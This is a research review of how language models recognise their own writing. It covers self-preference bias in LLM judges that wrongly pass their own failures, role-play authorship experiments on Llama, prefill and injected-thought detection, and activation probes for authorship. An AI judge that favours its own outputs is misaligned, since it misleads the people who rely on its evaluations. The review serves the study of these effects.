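*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests the explanation on self-preference, using nine open models that judged outputs against a checklist. It divides how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found easiest to predict, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. Self-preference on programming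 problems therefore persisted among highly predictable outputs. However, that quarter is a broad group, and the judges' own outputs may have been the most predictable ones in it.

On the same programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. This difference does not necessarily mean that recognition caused the preference.

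G. and Lindsey propose that the two studies can also be reconciled if predictability affects a model's output through one internal route and its explicit statements about authorship depend on another. A model might then respond to its own text as familiar without using that familiarity when asked who wrote it.

### One model in 23 roles

Asvin G. tested the comparative account on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by changing the character that judged the text as well as the one that wrote it. Llama played 22 characters, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. As each character, it wrote one-sentence summaries of the same 30 news articles. It then judged all the summaries as each of the 22 characters and as the unmodified Assistant, and Asvin G. recorded the probability it gave to the answer "Me". The results form a matrix of 23 judges by 22 writers, and each of its 506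 cells is the average probability over about 30 summaries.

Before that, Asvin G. gave the Assistant an ordinary self-recognition task. The Assistant assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries. That probability fell sharply for summaries Llama had written at a temperature of 2.5 or more, which makes its choice of words close to random and unlike its usual style.

The Assistant was also about as confident that it had written summaries by Llama's base model and another set of summaries that it had not generated in the normal way. Asvin G. suggests that it recognised them as something it could have produced. That fits any account in which the model judges how a text is written, whether by its predictability or by stored facts about style. A high probability of "Me" is therefore not a reliable sign that this model wrote the text.

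The Assistant refuses to claim memorised passages, even though it reads them with very low entropy. This counts against the simple account, but it is less clear evidence for the comparative one, because a likelihood ratio of about 1 shouldn't push the probability of "Me" close to zero. Llama may have rejected the Declaration of Independence because it knew who wrote it. Asvin G. found that Llama could recognise famous authors from a few snippets, and that this ability shared some internal features with self-recognition.

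When the Assistant judged the 22 characters' summaries, its verdicts closely followed a quantity that Asvin G. calls the entropy gap:

entropy gap = *H*(Assistant reading the character's text) − *H*(character reading its own text)

Each *H* is the average entropy over the summary's tokens. A librarian's summary is about as easy for the Assistant to predict as for the librarian, so the gap is small. A pirate's summary leaves the Assistant much less certain than the pirate, so the gap is large. Across the 22 characters, the correlation between the gap and the Assistant's probability of "Me" was −0.81. (On a smaller panel of ten characters it was −0.88.)

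A second measure compared Llama's average activations when it played each character with its activations as the Assistant. The further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less the Assistant claimed the character's text as its own. The correlation was strongest at the fifth of the model's 80 layers, at −0.88, and its magnitude was at least 0.74 at every layer.

These correlations are far stronger than any Ackerman and Panickssery found, but they come from only 22 characters. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.81 runs from about −0.92 to −0.59. Some of the characters also overlap, such as the professor and the academic, so there are fewer than 22 independent cases.

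The bigger problem is that the correlations don't show what the Assistant relies on. A pirate's summary is full of words that no assistant would use. Those words make the summary hard for the Assistant to predict and move Llama's activations away from their usual position. A judge that knew only that assistants don't talk like pirates would also conclude that an assistant didn't write it. The Assistant would therefore deny writing the summary whether it relied on the entropy gap or on stored knowledge of style.

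### When a pirate judges a dragon

The rest of the matrix provides a harder test. As the pirate, Llama gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. It gave 0.96 to the poet's summaries as the dragon, but 0.18 to the dragon's as the poet. If Llama claimed whatever resembled the style of the character it was playing, the two numbers in each pair should be about equal, because the similarity between two styles is the same in both directions.

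Response bias could explain these two examples, however. If Llama is generally more inclined to answer "Me" when playing a pirate than a dragon, and when playing a dragon than a poet, both pairs would be lopsided even if its judgements of style were symmetrical. The variation in each character's verdicts from one writer to the next is more informative, because a general inclination to say "Me" can't produce it.

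Asvin G. compared three ways of predicting those verdicts:

| Measure | What it compares | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own entropy | Nothing, since it uses only how certain the judge is | Fairly well for judges close to the Assistant |
| Gap between judge and writer | The judge's entropy with the writer's | Fairly well for judges close to the Assistant |
| Advantage over the Assistant | The Assistant's entropy with the judge's | Best for distinctive judges, such as the pirate and dragon |

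The first measure, a version of the simple account, worked for characters such as the professor but not for distinctive ones such as the pirate. Whether the pirate claimed a text depended less on how certain it was when reading the text than on how much more certain it was than the Assistant would have been. For example, if the pirate reads a summary with an entropy of 1.0 nats and the Assistant reads it with 1.8 (invented figures), the pirate's advantage is 0.8 nats, and it should be inclined to claim the summary.

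Asvin G. then replaced the Assistant in this comparison with each of the other 22 characters. The Assistant was among the three best references out of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it ranked between 15th and 22nd for judges that resembled it. Llama's base model ranked only slightly higher for those judges, between 11th and 19th.

Asvin G.'s explanation is that the model runs an implicit likelihood-ratio test. When Llama plays a pirate, it has information about how a pirate writes from the system prompt and about how the Assistant writes from its training. It has no information about how the dragon writes, so the Assistant is the only alternative it can use. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible. It recorded the activations of three chat models while they played up to 275 roles. In all three, roles differed most along a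 dimension with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and ones such as reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the reviewers' and consultants' end. The Assistant is therefore a natural reference point in these models, though that doesn't show that they compare texts with it.

A more ordinary explanation of why the Assistant makes a good reference is that some summaries are harder for every reader to predict, perhaps because they contain unusual names. Subtracting one reader's entropy from another's removes this shared difficulty and leaves what is specific to the pirate. The calculation helps the researcher predict the verdicts, but Llama need not perform it. Llama might respond directly to nautical slang, which is also what gives the pirate its advantage.

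The predictions are also only moderately accurate. Asvin G. set aside one judge at a time and used the others to decide when to switch from predicting from the judge's own entropy to predicting from the judge's advantage over the Assistant. For the judge left out, the predicted verdicts correlated with the real ones at 0.47 on average. The typical error was 22% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

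Another experiment is consistent with the idea that the model weighs up possible writers. Llama answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then reread each answer under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, its surprise was two to three times as high as under the original prompt, but by the 80th token the difference was much smaller. Asvin G. interprets this as the model gradually concluding that the speaker is not the Assistant. It could also be ordinary adaptation to style, since any good predictor adjusts to what it has already read, and nobody had asked Llama who wrote the answers. If the model does compare possible writers, most of the evidence about authorship comes early in a text, which may explain how Llama can recognise its own work from a single sentence.

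### Changing the activations

Correlations can't show whether Llama uses its uncertainty to judge authorship, so Asvin G. also changed Llama's activations directly. The experiment used 20 of the Assistant's summaries and 20 human ones. Before this change, Llama gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. Asvin G. then pushed the activations in the first 29 layers towards lower or higher entropy, at different places in the prompt.

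| Where the activations changed | Effect on Llama's own summaries | Effect on human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, towards low entropy | Rose to about 0.99 | Rose to about 0.99 |
| Everywhere, towards high entropy | Fell to about 0.05 | Fell to about 0.05 |
| Before the summary, towards low entropy | Little change | Rose to 0.71 |
| On the summary only, in either direction | Fell to about 0.06 | Stayed low |

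The last row is the most surprising. Low-entropy activations on a human summary did not make Llama more likely to label that summary as its own, although they should have if Llama identified its own text by how predictable it was. They also made Llama label summaries it had written as someone else's. Llama's answer moved in the expected direction only when Asvin G. changed activations outside the text that Llama was judging.

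Asvin G. suggests that the direction carries a running average of uncertainty over the preceding context. The model would store this average before the summary begins and use it for its verdict. A version of the direction limited to such averages had about 90% of the original effect. The average could be part of a comparison between the summary and the model's predictions.

The same figures also fit a change in response bias. When Asvin G. steered everywhere, Llama's own summaries and the human ones had the same probability, so Llama no longer distinguished them. Steering before the summary raised the human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71, while Llama's own stayed near 0.85. If we treat these averages as rates of answering "Me", Llama gave that answer much more often and distinguished the summaries much less well, with d′ falling from about 2.0 to about 0.5. The steering clearly affects Llama's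 answer, but it may do so by lowering the threshold for answering "Me", without changing how Llama processes the text.

The fall in both directions on the summary itself may have an equally simple cause. A strong enough push either way could distort the activations so much that the text no longer looks like Llama's own writing. The experiment used only 20 summaries of each kind and a single model, so it can't show whether this is the cause.

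Asvin G. reports spending considerable time looking for the circuit behind self-recognition without identifying it. The first 20 to 30 layers seem to matter most. Across 100 texts, no single internal measure of entropy or surprise correlated with the model's verdict at more than about 0.58. Asvin G. takes this as a sign that the model combines several kinds of information, including predictability.

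### A model or a character?

Asvin G. describes what Llama does as recognising the Assistant, and the matrix supports this. The same weights wrote every summary in it, so a judge that recognised the model should have claimed them all. Instead, the Assistant claimed those by characters that write like it and denied writing the rest. Among the other characters Llama played, a summary's author was always the most likely to claim it. Llama largely answered "did you write this?" as the character it was playing.

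If a model recognises its own writing by the character it expresses, it may be unable to tell its own Assistant from another company's. Lu and colleagues found that roles differed mainly along one dimension, which was nearly the same in all three of their models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The roles' positions along this dimension correlated at more than 0.92 between any two of the models. The default characters differed slightly. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and diplomatic. But all three sound like a helpful consultant, and the differences might not show in a one-sentence summary.

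St. Amand and colleagues say they did not explore how to define "self". But most of their judges did better than chance at telling their own writing from that of equally rated chat models. Recognising a generic assistant can't explain this result. Unless each model's own taste explains it, its Assistant must have recognisable habits of its own.

A model's predictions depend partly on the particular model as well as the character it is playing. G. and Lindsey had five models, including Llama 3.1 70B, all write as pirates and then all as scientists. With both characters, each model had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading another model's. When Llama both wrote and read the text as different characters, its entropy was lowest when the two characters matched, and lowest of all when both were the Assistant.

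Llama's predictions therefore contain information that could help it pick out its own pirate from four others. G. and Lindsey measured only entropy in that experiment, so we don't know whether Llama would use this information if asked which pirate it had been.

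## Recognising one's own text while writing it

Partway through a reply, a model has information besides the text, because it has already made predictions about what the reply would contain. Suppose a user asks about a food, the model is about to describe pizza, and a researcher starts the answer with "Haggis is". The model could then detect that these words don't match what it was about to write. It usually can't make this comparison when judging text from another conversation.

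The plan can survive because the model stores results from earlier tokens. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These lists make up the key-value cache. By the end of the user's question, the cache can already reflect what the model is about to say. Some researchers call this a cached intention, though the term need not mean more than a prediction the model made before the reply began.

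The cache doesn't record who supplied a word, because activations depend only on the tokens so far. They are the same whether the model picked "Haggis" or a researcher typed it. If the model picked a very unlikely word by chance, that word would also look like someone else's. The model therefore has to infer interference from how badly the text fits what it was going to write.

### More certain about its own text

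G. and Lindsey first looked for signs of recognition that don't require asking the model whether it wrote the text. They put the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, to five chat models, mostly from 2024: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, as if it had written them, while the researchers measured its entropy at each token.

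Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This rules out the explanation that some models' answers are easier for every model to predict. If Llama's answers were the easiest to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on them.

The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A difference of 0.1 nats is like choosing among 11% more equally likely tokens at each step, and a difference of 0.4 nats is like choosing among 49% more.

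It also depended on post-training. Llama's base model read the chat model's answers with about the same entropy as other models' answers. To find out when the difference appears, G. and Lindsey used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training:

| Stage of training | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
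| After training on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, but higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

The effect therefore appeared before the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model is trained on its own output. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and have no full explanation.

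This effect has been called implicit recognition, but as with low perplexity, a model could show it just by having a style, without using that style to decide who wrote the text.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to the surprise of the tokens that the model reads. They gave Llama a fixed context, added one token and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

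Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

*H* is the entropy before the token, *S* is the token's surprise and Δ*H* is the change in entropy. The slope *a* is the model's sensitivity to unexpected tokens, and *β* is the change in entropy when *S* equals its expected value, *H*.

Suppose *H* is 0.5 nats, *a* is 0.1 and *β* is −0.3 (invented figures). A token with a surprise of 0.5 is as surprising as expected, so entropy falls by 30%, to 0.35. A token with a surprise of 3 makes the fraction (3 − 0.5)/0.5, or 5, so entropy rises by 20%, to 0.6. A run of the model's own tokens would keep entropy low, and foreign tokens would keep raising it.

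The slope was similar for chat replies and web pages, and for the chat and base models. But *β* was strongly negative only in chat replies, where entropy fell even after a token of ordinary surprise. The researchers measured this at the start of replies, where entropy may fall anyway once the model has begun to answer.

Steering supports the causal claim. Pushing Llama's activations towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of its output, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it. Steering along the direction that encoded Llama's own entropy had almost no such effect. In chat replies, steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats.

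### Disrupting the plan

Chat models largely settle on a topic before they begin to write, so G. and Lindsey could test what happens when the reply starts on a different topic. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other specified it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They took the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and put them at the start of its reply to the open prompt.

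In all eight subjects, the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same words followed the specific prompt. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, but the figure, section heading and discussion match the result given here.) The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because naming a topic narrowed down what could come next.

The rise in entropy could come from a conflict between the inserted words and the model's plan. A foreign style can't explain it, because the model itself had written those words. But an open question may also leave more room for variety later in the answer, even after the topic is fixed. A control could start the reply to the open prompt with the food the model was going to choose anyway. If entropy stayed low, the conflict would be the better explanation.

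### Asking whether someone prefilled the reply

The same pairs of prompts let G. and Lindsey test whether Llama 3.1 70B could report a prefill when asked. The test had four steps:

1. A system prompt told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. It had to answer the question, look for signs of prefilling and end with a verdict.
2. Llama wrote its answer to the open prompt, either freely or after an inserted opening.
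3. The researchers replaced the cache entries for the user's question with entries from the paired prompt, which had the same number of tokens. They left the reply as it was.
4. Llama gave its verdict using the altered cache.

This replacement is called cache patching. The table shows its effect in the two cases, with pizza standing for whatever food Llama chose.

| Llama's reply to "Think of a food" | Cache entries swapped in | Verdict without the swap | Verdict after the swap |
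|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer, about pizza | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| An answer that starts with the inserted words "Haggis is" | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

In the first case, the researchers produced a false alarm in all eight subjects. Swapping from the first token of the reply worked in five, and the other three needed a different moment. For the second case, they used the five subjects in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, Llama's probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards it fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

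The swap worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished answering, just before it began to analyse the reply. Llama must therefore have read the question's cache entries during the analysis, rather than relying only on a signal stored while writing.

In the patching experiment, Llama's verdict flipped without a change to a single word of the reply, so style alone can't have determined it. Llama's explanations, however, were about style, which could give the impression that it knew its own style well. The system prompt had suggested looking for unnatural phrasing and changes of voice. In one transcript, Llama's explanation for flagging a prefilled description of a colour was that a phrase seemed more elaborate than its usual language.

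I am less sure that the swap isolates an intention. The cache entries for "Describe haggis" contain the question as well as any plan for answering it. After the swap, a reply about pizza is a bad answer to the question, so a model that only checked whether the reply fitted the question would also classify it as foreign. The original detection is harder to explain by such a check, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin. In the published transcripts, Llama first introduces its choice with a phrase like "The concept I've chosen".

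### Two routes to recognition

Llama might have reached its verdict using the same surprise signal that changes its entropy. To check, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into two parts. At each layer, they took the difference between what Llama's attention retrieved from the original cache and what it retrieved from the altered one. They then added back either only the part of this difference that lay in the directions for entropy and surprise, or only the remainder.

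Swapping only the entropy and surprise part did not change the verdict, but swapping only the remainder reproduced the full effect. G. and Lindsey conclude that implicit recognition and explicit reports use different mechanisms.

The information retrieved from the question was probably about the topic, and the experiment is good evidence that it was not about surprise. But a later step could still turn a topic mismatch into a surprise signal, since the researchers filtered only what attention retrieved. The conclusion may also be specific to prefills, because pushing Llama towards low entropy did change its authorship verdicts in Asvin G.'s study of characters.

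### Planting an intention

A better test of intention would change the model's plan while keeping the question the same. Lindsey came close to this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tested Claude models released up to 2025. The model read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and had to say which word came to mind. The researcher prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

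Lindsey then added a pattern of activations for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended, and it also made up a reason for having thought of it.

The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the concept had to match. Adding the right pattern after the prefilled word did not work either, so the timing mattered. The model could still copy out the sentence when asked, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it read. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

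This is stronger evidence for a stored intention than cache patching, because the question stayed the same. Lindsey had also recorded each pattern just before the model began an answer about that word, when an intention to talk about it would be present. But the injection might have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, and "bread" would then be a sensible reply to it. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule that out. Lindsey accepts that the model could be checking anything from the raw text to a finished plan.

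Whichever it was, the model needed no knowledge of its style. A single word has hardly any style to recognise.

### Detecting that something is wrong

In other experiments in the same paper, Lindsey told models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked them directly whether they detected one and what it was about. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials.

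In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that a model can detect such an injection without knowing its content. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If Qwen had partial access to the content, its wrong answers should have been related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

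Lederman and Mahowald's other experiments also separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When they stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took up to about 43. They suggest that Qwen first detects that something is unusual and identifies the concept later, as the steering pushes it to talk about that concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise finds that detection and identification depend on largely separate mechanisms.

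The objection applies only partly to prefilled words. An unrelated concept did not affect Opus 4.1's answer in the same way as the matching one, so the process behind the answer must have been sensitive to content, not just to whether something odd had happened. But that process may return only "fits" or "doesn't fit". The model could then reject "bread" without being able to say which word it had planned, and its invented reasons for accepting the word suggest that it has little access to where the word came from. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to knowledge of injections.

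Lederman and Mahowald also ran a test closer to this case. In the original prompt, the model replies "Ok" when the researcher explains the experiment. They replaced "Ok" with the concept word, so the model appeared to have answered "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought. This suggests that an odd word in a model's own turn isn't enough to make it report odd activations. They did not ask the models whether they had meant to say the word.

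Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) extend the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by telling models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without changing any activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought, and they could not tell prompt manipulation from injection even when "manipulated through the prompt" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, which isn't enough to show that they monitor their own states.

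Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal. They asked models to identify which of ten positions an injection had occurred at. Gemma 3 12B was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, so it had information about where the change occurred and not just whether there was one.

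This dispute matters less for self-recognition than it may seem, because a model can detect that a word doesn't fit its plan without representing the plan as its own. A simple comparison of the word with the plan would be enough to produce the verdict. The explanation does require information to last in the cache until someone asks about it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. When given a document explaining how this might work, a model detected 39.9% of the concepts that researchers had injected earlier in the conversation, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Without a document, the injection had almost no effect on the model's answers.

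### When style matters again

Experiments on newer models suggest that intention is only part of how a model recognises its own text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for either its usual choice or the other one into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn.

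They measured whether the model said, when asked, that someone had inserted text, and whether it ended up rejecting the choice that the text argued for. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of inserted texts that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and almost never flagged its own untouched replies.

To separate style from preference, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. The table gives odds ratios, the factor by which each change multiplied the odds. A ratio of 4.7, for example, would raise a rate of 10% to about 34%.

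| Model | Flagging: another model's style | Flagging: opposite preference | Rejecting the choice: another model's style | Rejecting the choice: opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

Style mostly affected whether the Claude models flagged the text, while preference mostly affected whether they went back to their usual choice. Another model's style made no difference to whether Gemini 3 Flash flagged the text.

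When the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus 4.5's real replies to imitate, Opus flagged far fewer of the opposing texts. The rate fell from 34% to 6% for text inserted in its reasoning, from 35% to zero for answers, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. The texts still argued for a choice that Opus had rejected every time. If Opus had judged them mainly against a stored intention, closer imitation of its style should have made little difference.

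When text conflicts with the model's plan, the model may instead change its answer without denying that it wrote the text. On questions about ethics and AI risk, Opus rejected 86.8% of the opposing choices that researchers had inserted into its reasoning, but it detected the insertions with 52.7% accuracy, close to chance. When it objected openly, it tended to blame the question or call the earlier answer its own mistake.

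These results show that intention and style can both affect whether a model disowns part of its reply, and that how much each matters varies with the model and the test. They don't contradict the experiments with haggis and bread, which used different models and much cruder mismatches.

A model asked about a prefill has usually continued the text in its own words, so it can compare the two parts and look for a break, as a reader can with an edited story. The effect of style on the Claude models therefore doesn't necessarily show that they know their own style. Opus also had an easier clue when the insertion was in its reasoning. In 97% of its explanations for those cases, it mentioned an unusual structure, mainly a visible reasoning marker that it rarely produces in casual replies.

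In records of programming work, hidden formatting tags, another surface cue, changed how often Opus 4.5 attributed text to another author. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models also showed the quality heuristic, as they were more likely to identify successful work as their own than failed work.

An ordinary self-recognition test can also give a model access to its plan. When the texts are placed in assistant turns, the model can form the same predictions as it did when it first wrote the answer. If models relied heavily on those predictions, this format should raise their scores, but it usually lowered them in St. Amand and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.1 was an exception, as it did better in this format against equally rated models. It was also one of the two models that responded most strongly to Lindsey's planted intentions. This suggests a possible link, but one model is weak evidence.

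## What directions inside the model show

With open models such as Llama, researchers can look for signs of authorship in the model's activations as well as its answers. Their findings can support three different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Authorship is readable from the activations | A classifier trained on some texts predicts the author of new ones |
| The model uses this information to answer | Removing it makes the model worse at separating its own texts from others, and not just less willing to claim texts |
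| The information concerns the model's own style | It separates the model's texts from those of similar models, and doesn't just reflect tone, quality or length |

A model's activations contain a lot of information about any text it reads, much of which may never affect its answer. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but children don't use their bones to work out how old they are.

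### Reading authorship from the activations

The clearest evidence that authorship can be read from a model's activations comes from *LLM Self-Recognition*. Four small models from the Llama and Ministral families summarised 8,192 short BBC articles in one or two sentences. Each model then read its own summaries and the human ones while the researchers recorded its activations at a layer near the middle. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, giving one list of a few thousand numbers per text, and trained a linear classifier on 80% of the lists. The classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

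The table compares the classifier with perplexity. Each figure is the percentage of random pairs, each containing one of the model's own summaries and one human summary, that the method puts in the right order. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Classifier, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Classifier, text alone | Perplexity, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
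| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

The classifier worked almost as well when the model no longer had the prompt, which contained the article, but perplexity did not. The activations therefore contain information about authorship that perplexity does not capture.

Simple surface cues don't seem to explain the result. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers put all the summaries in lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the pairs closest in length. A classifier trained on one subject, such as technology, also scored above 99% on others, such as entertainment.

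A model's answers can be much less accurate than its activations would allow. When Llama 3 8B judged one-sentence BBC summaries without the article, it favoured its own over the human one only 40.6% of the time. The classifier scored 99.2% on a very similar task using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer model. Llama 3 8B's activations probably separated the texts too, but its answers did not reliably reflect the difference.

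In these tests, though, the researchers trained the classifier on thousands of labelled examples, so it could identify the model's texts even if the model couldn't. The model's activations only had to differ between the two kinds of text, as they would between French and English. That difference may not require much processing. At the first layer, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B still scored about 97% without the prompt. Activations there mostly reflect individual words, so a program that counted words might do nearly as well.

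In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers ran two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and added a different random direction to each copy's activations while it wrote. An unaltered copy then read the texts. A small neural network used the unaltered copy's activations to identify which altered copy had written a text, and was right 99.1% of the time. Llama can't have learned either copy's style in training, because the researchers chose the directions at random afterwards. Identifying the writer this accurately from a model's activations therefore doesn't require the model to know its own style.

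The summary experiment also compares each model's summaries only with human ones. To see how specific the classifiers were, the researchers tested them on other models' summaries. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time when telling Llama's own summaries from human ones, and 98.7% of the time with Ministral's. It had learned to recognise machine summaries in general, or at least something that these two models' summaries share.

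The Ministral classifier was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to between 77% and 81% on the Llama models' summaries. If half the texts were human-written and it still classified nearly all of those correctly, it must have labelled about 54% to 62% of the Llama summaries as Ministral's. The researchers conclude that the activations contain traces partly specific to each model. They may be right, but length could explain some of the drop, because Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens, compared with 31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for humans.

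### When the answers don't match the activations

*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with each other as well as with humans. The texts were answers to questions about medicine, law, finance, psychology and general topics, written by human experts, ChatGPT and three open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B). When the open models judged one text at a time, they averaged 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8% correct.

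The sources were much easier to tell apart by the models' activations. When Zhou and colleagues plotted Qwen's activations for 400 texts from each source, the sources formed separate clusters. When they added the question of whether Qwen had written the text, Qwen's own texts moved further from the rest, while the human and ChatGPT texts became harder to separate. We would expect this if the question led Qwen to sort texts into its own and everybody else's. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

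Zhou and colleagues call this "implicit territorial awareness" and argue that the information gets lost when the model converts its activations into a word. That explanation seems incomplete, because every yes-or-no answer discards nearly everything in the activations, yet models answer many such questions correctly. If the information were lost, scores should also be near 50%, but Qwen got only 32.9% right when the other texts were ChatGPT's. Unless many of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no", Qwen's answers did depend on who wrote the text, but were usually wrong.

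To correct the answers, the researchers took the final layer's activations for a set of the model's own texts and a set of other texts, and found the 64 directions that best captured each set's activations. They then measured how strongly a new text's activations pointed along each set of directions, attributed the text to the author with the stronger match, and pushed the activations towards the word for that answer.

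| Model | Own answers, average | After correction: human texts | ChatGPT texts | Other open models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.4% | 99.5% | 94.3% | 65.7% (Llama), 73.5% (DeepSeek) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 67.3% | 76.1% | 63.5% (Qwen), 60.0% (DeepSeek) |
| DeepSeek 8B | 48.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 86.3% (Qwen), 72.5% (Llama) |

The corrected scores measure how well the outside rule works rather than how well the model recognises itself, because the rule picks the author and the push then forces the model to give that answer. The scores still provide more evidence that authorship is readable than those for the summaries do, because they include comparisons with similar models, which were mostly harder than comparisons with humans or ChatGPT. Llama's low scores may be partly due to a crude rule, since the linear classifier separated Llama's summaries from human ones almost perfectly.

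### Building an authorship vector

To find out whether a model uses information about authorship, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens to its answers. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with a single direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They call it the self-recognition vector, but "authorship vector" is a safer name because it doesn't assume that the direction represents recognition. They built it in four steps:

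1. They took 734 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a human, that Llama had already judged correctly and with high confidence in the individual format.
2. They asked Llama about each text again, this time with two options such as "Someone else" and "Me". They varied the wording and balanced which option was A and which was B. Llama was right about 68% of the time, and they kept the 290 pairs in which it judged both texts correctly.
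3. At each layer, they averaged Llama's activations for its own texts and for the human ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The most useful difference came from the end of the prompt, just before Llama answered.
4. They removed the part of this difference that reflected the answer words.

For the last step, they gave Llama simple prompts that called for "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" or "He". The differences between its activations for these answers gave a nuisance direction, **n**, with a length of 1. They then subtracted the part of the authorship vector, **v**, that pointed along it:

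**v**new = **v** − (**v** · **n**)**n**

The product **v** · **n** measures how far **v** extends along **n**, so the new vector is at right angles to the nuisance direction.

This removes an obvious problem, but the vector could still represent either who wrote the text or which answer Llama was about to give. In all 290 pairs, Llama claimed the text it had written and denied writing the other, so the two explanations can't be separated. Texts that Llama had misjudged could have separated them, but the researchers had excluded those texts.

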